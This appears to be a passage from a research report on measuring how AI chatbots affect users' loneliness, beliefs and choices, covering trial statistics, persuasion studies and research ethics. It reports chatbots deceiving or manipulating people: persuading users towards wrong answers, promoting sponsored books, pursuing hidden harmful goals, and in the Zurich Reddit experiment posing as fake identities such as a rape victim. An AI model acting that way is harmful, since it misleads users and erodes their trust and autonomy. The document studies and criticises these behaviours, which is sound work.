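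They suggest that AI assistants replace the small exchanges that come with asking for help. In written answers at the end, some people said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI, but only 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people this way. About 42% described better social interactions in general, and about as many reported little or no change.

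*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among ten frequent users in South Korea who gave up language models for four working days. Participants worried that asking other people would burden them. Some asked anyway, and two found people more helpful than the AI. With ten participants and no control group, the study can only illustrate the explanation.

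It is less clear why people were still less lonely two weeks after the break. The two-week group said they were using AI less than the control group, which might explain it. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The records may be too noisy to show a real difference, or people in the two-week group may have reported less use because they felt they ought to be using AI less. If they had gone back to their old habits, the lasting effect would need another explanation, such as revived friendships.

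### How the trial detected such a small effect

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD. By the standard power formula, the 500 people who completed the final survey would be enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.25 SD. The researchers could detect effects less than half that size because they surveyed each person once before the break and four times during the two weeks.

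Suppose that any two of a person's loneliness scores have a correlation of r, and that researchers compare the average of m later surveys with one baseline. The variance of the estimated effect is then

(1 − r) × (1 + 1/m)

times what it would be with a single survey and no baseline. With four later surveys and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is the square root of the variance, so it halves from about 0.09 SD to 0.045 SD. This matches the standard error that the reported p-value implies. The trial could therefore reliably detect about 0.13 SD. More surveys would have helped little, because even an unlimited number would reduce the variance only from 0.25 to 0.2.

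A standard error of 0.045 SD gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the fall in loneliness could be tiny or almost twice as large as the estimate. The lower half of this range deserves more weight because significant estimates from a trial this imprecise tend to overstate small effects. An estimate in this trial had to be at least 0.088 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, only about one such trial in five would reach significance, and the significant estimates would average 0.11 SD, more than double the true effect. Even if the true effect were 0.10 SD, the significant estimates would average about 0.13 SD.

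The social media trials suggest that this exaggeration happens in practice. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from a trial with only 140 people. Weighted by precision, the seven averaged 0.11 SD, about twice what the researchers found in their own far larger study. The earlier trials also differed in platform and timing, so exaggeration may not fully explain the gap. Still, a larger trial of giving up AI would probably find an effect smaller than 0.10 SD. An effect that small could still matter, because in the earlier example of a threshold at 2 SD, a shift of 0.05 SD moves about 280,000 people per 100 million across the threshold.

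The follow-up estimate of 0.16 SD comes from a single survey of 442 people, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30 SD, so it doesn't show that the benefit grew.

### More of the control group dropped out

In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. The researchers had given the control group a one-day break partly to prevent such a gap, but the two-week group probably had more reason to stay in the study because they had $80 at stake, compared with $5.71 for the control group.

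The two-week group's finishers therefore include some people who would have dropped out if assigned to the control group. If these extra finishers were becoming less lonely anyway, the two-week group would look better off even if giving up AI had no effect.

The economist David Lee proposed a way to work out how much this could matter, called trimming bounds. The method assumes that everyone who would finish as a control would also finish in the treatment group, an assumption that the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog explains with a worked example. The extra finishers then make up

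(85.9 − 74.3) / 85.9 ≈ 13.5%

of those in the two-week group, or about 36 of 263 people. Nobody knows which 36, so analysts try both extremes. They first remove the 36 loneliest people and recalculate the effect, then put them back and remove the 36 least lonely. Apart from sampling error, the true effect on people who would have finished in either group lies between the two results.

If scores are normally distributed, removing 13.5% of people from one end moves the average by about 0.25 SD, much more than the estimated effect. The bounds are narrower if analysts compare people who were equally lonely at the start. If the first and last surveys have a correlation of 0.8, the SD of these people's final scores is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times the original, so trimming moves the average by about 0.15 SD. An estimate of −0.10 SD would then have bounds of −0.25 and +0.05 SD. *Generalizing trimming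 bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* describes how to narrow the bounds further using many baseline characteristics.

Because these rough bounds include zero, drop-out alone could have produced the result. In that worst case, the 36 extra finishers would have to end the trial about 0.7 SD less lonely than other finishers in their group who had started at the same level. Drop-out could also have hidden part of the benefit, for example if the controls who left were the ones growing lonelier.

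In their main analysis, Zhao and colleagues instead included the early answers of people who later dropped out, and assumed that these people would have gone on to answer like similar people who stayed. As a check, they gave more weight to finishers who resembled the people who had left, and got a similar estimate. Neither method works if people left for reasons that the surveys did not record, such as a new relationship.

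The best remedy for attrition is to keep more participants through the final survey. In the 2018 Facebook trial, fewer than 2% of participants missed it. In the 2020 study, attrition differed by about two percentage points between the Facebook groups, and Allcott and colleagues could report trimming bounds for emotional state that excluded zero.

### Who stayed off AI?

Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished, 214 (81%) stayed off AI for the whole period. The estimate of −0.10 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it also covers the 49 who did not. To estimate the effect on people who complied because of their assignment, researchers divide by the difference in compliance:

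effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect / (share of the treatment group that abstained − share of the control group that abstained)

If nobody in the control group gave up AI for two weeks, this is −0.10 / 0.81 ≈ −0.12 SD. The confidence interval widens by the same factor, so the evidence is no stronger.

The formula assumes assignment had no effect on the people who broke the rules. But someone who gave in on the tenth day had already gone nine days without AI and may have benefited from them. In that case the effect on full compliers would be between −0.10 and −0.12 SD. On the other hand, if all 43 people who dropped out of the two-week group had gone back to AI, only 70% of the group would have complied, and the formula would give −0.14 SD. Some cheating may also have gone unnoticed. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but the researchers relied on people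 to report using other assistants on their phones.

Allcott and colleagues counted the share of days on which people used the platform instead of using the all-or-nothing definition. Their Facebook estimate of 0.060 SD already applies to complete abstinence, so it should not be compared with an intention-to-treat effect without adjustment.

Lapses can be informative too. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study with one period when people can bypass the block on AI and another when they cannot. The first period could show how often people choose to go back to AI, which is closer to a measure of dependence than any data collected under a complete block.

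### Changes to the plan

Zhao and colleagues registered a plan to compare the groups on the final survey, adjusting for the baseline. Their main analysis instead uses every survey and adjusts for demographics as well. They disclose both changes. They report that the estimate was similar when they used the registered type of model with weights for drop-out, and that the results held without the demographic adjustments.

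A similar estimate can still have a different p-value. With the same correlation of 0.8, a comparison using only the baseline and final surveys would have a standard error of about 0.054 SD, and an effect of 0.10 SD would have a p-value of about 0.07. Using all the surveys is sensible, but that choice may have affected whether the result was significant.

The researchers also treated loneliness and mood as separate registered hypotheses, so they did not correct the two tests for each other. This is defensible, but with a p-value of 0.028, loneliness would have narrowly missed the 0.025 limit that the Benjamini-Hochberg method sets for the smaller of two p-values. The evidence for increased contact with other people is stronger, since the increase appears in both the main and daily surveys and grew over time. However, all of these measures are self-reported, and the participants who gave up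 AI for two weeks knew they had done so.

### Who agreed to take part?

The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 2,895 of them were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend heavily on AI would presumably want more money or refuse altogether, so a trial like this tends to leave out the users one would worry about most. One of the South Korean participants said she would not have joined in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

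Selection was even stronger in the Facebook study. Meta invited 10.6 million users, and fewer than 1% of them completed the experiment. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in education, politics and other recorded characteristics, but weighting can't correct for differences that weren't recorded, such as a wish to quit. A company could learn something about people who don't take part by randomly offering some users $40 a week and others $200 to take a break, then checking whether those who accept only the higher offer respond differently to the break.

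### What removal does not measure

Trials that take a chatbot away can misestimate the harm of using one, because stopping doesn't simply reverse the effects of starting. If a user has drifted away from two close friends over three years, two weeks without AI may not restore those friendships, and the trial would underestimate the harm. A trial could also overestimate the harm if participants postpone work. Several of the South Korean participants put tasks off until they could use AI again, which frees an evening during a short break but not over a year. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working hours, but hours don't measure how much work people got done.

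Social media allows a rough comparison between the effects of adoption and removal. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered launch to estimate that Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That is somewhat more than the 0.060 SD improvement from giving up Facebook in 2020. But early Facebook had no news feed and its users were students, so the difference can't be attributed to adoption itself.

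The effects of AI may build up over time. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while usual daily time on AI made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. However, account age was not randomized, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

The trial also doesn't show what would happen if everyone stopped using AI. As in the earlier example of phone calls, the benefit of stopping could be larger than the trial's estimate if people's friends stopped too. It could also be smaller, because colleagues who still use AI may have more time to answer participants' questions during the trial. Allcott and colleagues give a similar warning about Facebook, whose value to each user depends on how many others use it.

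Finally, these trials remove every feature of the assistant at once, including its speed, knowledge, flattery and constant availability. A developer who learns that two weeks without AI made people less lonely still doesn't know whether to make the model less warm, have it suggest asking a friend, or change nothing because the cause is convenience. Comparing versions of the assistant can answer that question but can't show whether all of them are harmful. A trial could make both comparisons by randomly assigning existing users to keep their usual assistant, switch to one that encourages them to ask other people, or go without.

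## Detecting shifts in users' beliefs and choices

Researchers can measure a person's loneliness every week, and few would dispute that more of it is worse. Choices are harder to study. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job makes that decision once, perhaps a month later, and the chat logs may not record it. Sharma and colleagues found users handing decisions over to Claude, but the logs can't show what those users would have decided alone.

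Asking users whether a chatbot swayed them doesn't help much, because they often can't tell when it has misled them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss science and logic questions with a chatbot. When nobody told participants the correct answers, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time. One that always argued for the right answer persuaded them no more often (38%).

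An experiment can measure how much advice changes people's choices, but good advice changes choices too, so a change alone doesn't show harm. Judging harm requires an outside standard, such as a medical guideline or an option that is plainly worse for the user. Researchers can also vary the quality of the advice. If bad advice changes people's choices as much as good advice does, they are probably not weighing it. Sometimes people do weigh advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom followed moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

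### Shifts that add up and shifts that cancel

Suppose a chatbot tells everyone who asks that renting a home is wiser than buying one. This advice pushes users in the same direction, so their shifts add up. Researchers can detect these shifts by comparing the average opinion, or the share of people who rent, between two randomly assigned groups.

A flattering chatbot might instead tell people that they were right all along. Renters would grow surer about renting and buyers surer about buying, so people would become more extreme while the average stayed the same. A chatbot that always recommended a compromise would make people more alike, again without changing the average. In both cases the statistic to compare is the SD of people's opinions. On a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of 50, a rise in the SD from 20 to 22 would increase the share of people below 10 or above 90 from 4.6% to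 6.9%. If opinions follow a bell curve, the number of people needed in each group is about

n ≈ 7.84 / (ln R)²

where R is the ratio of the two SDs and ln is the natural logarithm. Detecting a 10% rise takes about 860 people per group, and a 2% rise takes about 20,000. The SD would also rise if the chatbot merely confused people and scattered their opinions at random. To rule that out, researchers can ask for opinions before the conversation and check whether people moved further in the direction they already leaned, compared with the control group.

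Some choices, such as baby names, can't be averaged. Researchers can instead calculate the probability that two randomly chosen users pick the same name, which is the sum of the names' squared shares. This probability is 5% with 20 equally popular names, and rises to 20% if a chatbot spreads everyone evenly over only five. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar narrowing in 2024, when they gave some of about 300 writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories higher on average, but those stories were more like one another, which someone who read only one of them would not have noticed.

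Comparing final choices can miss even a large effect. If a chatbot moves 10% of voters from the left to the right and another 10% from the right to the left, an evenly split electorate stays evenly split. Researchers can detect these shifts only if they know how people had planned to vote. Since some people change their minds without a chatbot, researchers can then compare the share who changed their plans in the groups with and without one. Stating a plan may make people stick to it, so researchers should ask only a random half of each group about their plans and check whether the other half votes differently.

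### Testing a version on a real decision

Suppose a company suspects that its new model too readily advises users with broken cars to buy another car. With the old model, half of these users buy another car.

The company should assign each user a version when they first ask about a broken car, before any reply, and then follow everyone who asked. Including users who never raised the subject would shrink the measured difference between versions, because their choices would be unaffected.

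Researchers running a randomized field study also have to decide what to vary. Comparing whole model versions shows the total effect of an update but not which change caused it. Changing only the order of the options, or a phrase such as "most people in your position", shows whether that feature matters. None of these comparisons shows that the old model is neutral, so a third group could get the likely costs of each option without a recommendation, for comparison.

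People make the choice at a garage or dealership, so the company has to ask them what they chose. After four weeks, it sends every group the same short survey about what they did and how much they spent. It compares the share who bought a car and the whole distribution of spending, because the average could stay the same even if more people spent very little and more spent a lot. It repeats the survey after three months, since the new AI model may only have led people to buy sooner, with the other groups catching up later.

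To detect a rise from 50% to 52% with 80% power, the company needs

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

or about 10,000 answers per group. If 10 million users face such a decision, a two-point shift changes 200,000 of them, and no driver could tell whether theirs was one.

If the test shows that people favour whichever option comes first, the company can randomize the order for everyone. The order will still sway individuals, but the shifts will roughly cancel out, whereas shifts towards an advertiser that pays to come first every time will add up.

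### Patients who asked a chatbot first

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, came close to this design in real use. For a month, they gave randomly selected patients at a large public hospital in China the option to consult a chatbot before their appointments. The study covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits and took its outcomes from hospital records. The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time, but attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics.

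The patients' treatment shifted in the same direction. The offer of a chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients who got the offer used the chatbot. If the offer had no effect on the others, using the chatbot reduced prescriptions by 4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 points. At 17% take-up, such a study needs about 35 times as many people as it would if everyone used the chatbot.

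The researchers also randomized which doctors would see some of their patients with the chatbot. Those doctors treated the patients they saw without it no differently than other doctors treated theirs, so the chatbot had not changed their general habits.

It is unclear whether the shift harmed anyone. Doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, but some patients may have gone without drugs they needed. Chen and colleagues do not estimate the net effect. They attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of legal liability. This is plausible, but the experiment compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so it can't show what a less cautious chatbot would have done.

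### Votes, petitions and donations

Most studies of political persuasion by AI are survey experiments, in which paid participants talk to a chatbot that researchers have told to persuade them. One exception is a covert experiment on Reddit users. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey experiment, tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes and typically moved people about 9 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position.

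Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring its arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. Persuasion is therefore hard to spot in chat logs, because a reply full of facts looks like a good answer. The model's claims were also less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

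Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran survey experiments with chatbots before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author, as saying that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

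In the US, people were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate after talking to a chatbot supporting that candidate than after talking to one supporting the opponent. The gap was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. But each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. In Canada, talking to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney raised the share of people planning to vote for him by 5 points. If equal numbers of Canadians had talked to each side's chatbot, most of the effect would have cancelled out in the national result.

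A company that measures only opinions could also miss a change in what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 14,779 people in which AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured real donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

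In a 2026 study of harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind tested a model on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, using conversations about public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so counting such tactics in chat logs cannot replace measuring people's choices.

### Advice, shopping and writing

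In a study for the UK AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or about their hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and the rate stayed above 60% when the stakes were high. The people who discussed a problem ended up with no greater well-being than those who discussed hobbies. The conversations were part of a paid study, but the decisions were real. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of those decisions.

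Many of the 75% who followed the chatbot's advice may have already planned to do what it recommended, such as seeing a doctor, so it did not necessarily shift their decisions. Subtracting the 60% who followed advice after talking about hobbies doesn't isolate the chatbot's influence, because trying a new recipe is a different kind of decision. To measure shifted choices, researchers would have to randomize the recommendation. For example, the chatbot could advise some people to raise a problem at work now and others to wait a month, provided that both options were reasonable. The researchers would then compare the share of each group that had raised the problem within two weeks.

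*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes an experiment that randomized which books a chatbot promoted. One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. When the chatbot actively promoted these books, 61% of participants chose one, compared with 22% when the books only had sponsored placement in search results. Because of the randomization, good advice can't explain the difference. With a label and an advance warning, 56% still chose a sponsored book.

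A more detailed warning worked better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), where 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Pointing out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation cut the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. A company could test whether a slant influences users by warning a random group of them about it. If they decide differently from users who weren't warned, the slant was probably influencing the unwarned users. But the warning may also make people distrust good advice, so the company should test it on unslanted replies too.

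Writing assistants can influence people without giving any advice. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggested phrases favoured one side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues then ran two more survey experiments on other social issues, with 2,582 people in total. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

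Chatbots can also change whom people prefer to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the 981-person ChatGPT trial. Among people assigned to have personal conversations, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% over the month, while the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among people assigned non-personal topics. These are stated preferences, and the researchers did not check whether participants confided less in their friends.

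### How long do the shifts last?

The experiments on books and writing assistants measured people's choices or opinions in the same session, so they can't show whether the influence lasted. Several others followed people for weeks or months. The figure for Lin and colleagues comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*.

| Study | Setting | Last measurement | What remained |
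|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Paid conversation, real decisions | 2 to 3 weeks | About 75% reported having followed the advice |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Survey experiment | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect on opinions |
| Lin and colleagues | Survey experiment | 1 month | About a third of the effect on candidate preference |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, opinions | Survey experiment | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
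| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, donations | Survey experiment with real money | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect on a new donation |
| Chen and colleagues | Real use | Some months | A 1.6-point rise in testing, but no lasting fall in prescriptions |

A shift in opinion can fade and still have permanent consequences. If a chatbot persuades someone on the eve of an election, that person will vote before the effect wears off, and an employee who resigns usually can't take it back. A company should therefore measure the shift around when people decide, as well as months later.

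Follow-ups also need far more people. If a two-point shift shrinks to 0.8 points within a month, detecting the remaining shift takes about 61,000 people per group, so a follow-up with 10,000 per group would probably miss it.

### Experiments from inside the browser

Outside researchers can run some of these experiments without a platform's help. They ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before the user sees it.

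Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to run a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on the social network X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and published the results in *Science* in 2025. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and up in others', while control groups kept their usual feeds. People who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The participants were volunteers, but they used their own accounts and read real posts.

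An extension could do something similar on a chatbot's website. It could shuffle a list of recommended products, hide the sponsored ones, or add an instruction to the user's message, such as a request for three options without a favourite. With the volunteers' permission, it could also record which shops they visited next. The researchers could leave the site unchanged for a week to get a baseline, then randomly assign the changes and survey everyone a month later.

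Chatbots are harder to alter than feeds because each reply builds on the earlier ones. If the extension hides a recommendation, the chatbot may refer to it in its next message and confuse the user. Adding an instruction instead avoids this, since the chatbot then writes a different reply. Replies usually appear a few words at a time, so the extension may have to delay the text while changing it. The control group needs the same delay, or the experiment will partly compare a slow chatbot with a fast one.

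Browser extensions generally can't alter what people see in a chatbot's phone app. If volunteers do half their chatting in the app, an experiment that relies on an extension will understate the effect. Extensions also can't retrain the model, so outsiders can test the effect of a slanted list more easily than that of a new personality.

### Do paid participants behave like real users?

Survey experiments may overstate real influence because participants have agreed to pay attention. In the comparison with expert persuaders, political conversations with a persuader lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would argue with a chatbot about housing policy for that long outside a study. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30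 to 60 seconds. Science in Poland reports that the chatbots in the US election experiment had about four times the effect of traditional advertising. However, that figure comes from comparing separate studies, whereas the 5,267-person experiment tested both methods side by side.

The total effect also depends on how many people a chatbot reaches. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. If the chatbots had given all of them answers with the same slant, and this had changed 2% of their votes, 26,000 votes would have changed for every 10 million eligible voters. Applying the 2% to all 10 million would give 200,000.

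But these experiments may also understate influence. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more guarded. They also had not used the chatbot before, whereas many people use the same assistant every day and may trust what it says about politics because it has been right about other things, such as their taxes.

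Repeated use could also teach people to be careful. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each question, they followed a reliable chatbot 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. A cook soon finds out whether a chatbot's advice was bad, but someone who leaves a partner on its advice may never find out. One-off experiments are therefore more likely to overstate influence on decisions that give quick feedback than on decisions that give little or none.

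Participants may also say what they think researchers want to hear, but this can't easily explain effects that were still detectable five to ten months later. The hospital study avoids this problem by using medical records. Its patients were free to ignore the chatbot, and most did, so the average fall in prescriptions was 4.6 points, compared with an estimated 27 points among users. A survey experiment in which everyone has to chat comes closer to measuring the effect on users. To predict the average effect, researchers also need deployment data on how many people ask a chatbot about the decision.

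## Consent and the protection of the people studied

Telling people about a study lets them refuse, but it also changes who takes part and how they behave. This conflict is especially hard to avoid with diffuse harms, because researchers need very large numbers of ordinary users to detect them.

### What people have agreed to

| Design | What people agree to | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|
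| Log analysis | The service's terms and privacy policy | That researchers are analysing their conversations, or why |
| A/B test or holdout group | The same terms | That there is a test, or which version they have |
| Recruited trial or deactivation study | A consent form describing the tasks, risks and payment | Sometimes the hypothesis, or which version they have |
| Data donation | Sharing their chat histories with researchers | What a later analysis might reveal about them |

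Accepting terms of service is a weak form of consent. Few people read the terms, and users can't refuse the tests and still use the product. The terms are also worded broadly enough to cover almost anything. Skepchick's *Facebook's Unethical Research Project* (2014) quotes a Facebook policy that allowed the company to use data for "troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement". A user who agreed to similar terms for a chatbot might expect a test of a faster search box, but not a test of whether a new persona makes people miss the chatbot more.

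*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people are rarely aware of A/B tests on social media. It describes the risk as usually minimal because most tests compare messages or their format. For tests that cover sensitive topics or may be manipulative, it suggests getting people's consent or debriefing them (explaining the study afterwards).

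One project can involve several kinds of permission. In the joint work by OpenAI and MIT, an ethics board approved the trial, and ChatGPT users chose whether to answer the survey. The log analysis by Phang and colleagues protected people's privacy by using only software to process the conversations, but it did not let them choose whether to be included.

### What an ethics board reviews

An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), is an independent committee that reviews research on people before it begins. It checks that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and that the consent form is clear.

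A board can also waive consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions from the US rules. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the researchers must inform people afterwards where appropriate.

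Minimal risk means, roughly, no more risk than people face in daily life. This is an awkward standard for chatbots. If millions of people already talk to a warm chatbot every evening, a company could argue that the chatbot's risks are part of daily life, however large they are.

Company tests often fall outside this system. The US rules, known as the Common Rule, mainly cover research that the federal government conducts or funds. They also define research as work designed to produce general knowledge, which may exclude a test that only helps a company choose between two versions of its product.

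Even a university partner doesn't guarantee a full review. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment with vaccination adverts on Meta's platform. The University of Texas at Austin's review board exempted it, and the researchers did not seek consent, because Meta gave them only aggregate statistics. That reasoning makes sense for privacy, but it would not account for the main risk to users if a company made them more dependent and sent a professor only their average scores.

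### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds to find out whether emotions spread between friends. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the journal *PNAS* in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. The journal's editor, Verma, soon added a warning to the paper, titled *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014).

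The researchers ran two experiments in parallel. In one, software hid some posts by users' friends that contained positive words, and in the other it hid some that contained negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's ID. For the control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random. Software also counted the emotional words in users' own posts, so the researchers did not read them.

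When Facebook hid positive posts, people used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were 0.02 SD, and the researchers could detect such small, diffuse effects because each condition had about 155,000 people. However, people may write more gloomily without feeling any worse.

The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. But *Forbes* reported in 2014 that the company had added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

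Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main objections to Facebook's study, that participants had consented only to the standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed it. In Facebook's defence, the News Feed algorithm already hid most posts, the company continually tested changes to it, and the effects were tiny. Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Facebook and Kramer apologized, and *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that the backlash surprised the researchers, the company and the journal.

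### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In April 2024, researchers asked a University of Zurich ethics committee to review four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization. One involved AI agents taking part in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. It gave non-binding advice that the researchers should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

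The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the system used. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best in a tournament, and one of 34 accounts posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic, and others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For a third group, a model read the poster's history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics to tailor the reply.

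404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the instructions for that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the 1,532 released comments claimed an identity or personal experience.

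The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. In the researchers' draft, personalized replies scored far higher than those of nearly all human commenters. But Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* points out that the study did not control for bots, trolls or deleted posts, so some of the users who awarded deltas may have been bots.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. In their announcement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators said they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from values-based arguments to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. They noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members.

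Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought an experiment using AI-generated posts had harmed the Reddit forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were debating people (quoted in Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Individual consent forms would not fully address this harm, since the loss of trust also affects members who never encountered the bots.

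The researchers replied that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a team member had checked every comment for harm. According to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025), they also argued that people had to be unaware of the AI because real manipulators would not announce themselves. The university told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal.

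A warning would have changed how people responded, but the Zurich researchers could still have tested undisclosed AI arguments without having a bot pretend to be a rape victim. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from every participant in their largest persuasion study, though people who know they are in a study may not react to a bot as they would on Reddit.

The university formally warned the principal investigator, and the committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologized and agreed not to publish the results or use the data again. It remained unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers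 were therefore responsible.

### Testing without asking, and launching without testing

Critics say that a company testing a product for harm exposes people to that harm without their permission. Defenders answer that launching the product untested exposes everyone, and the company may never find out what happened.

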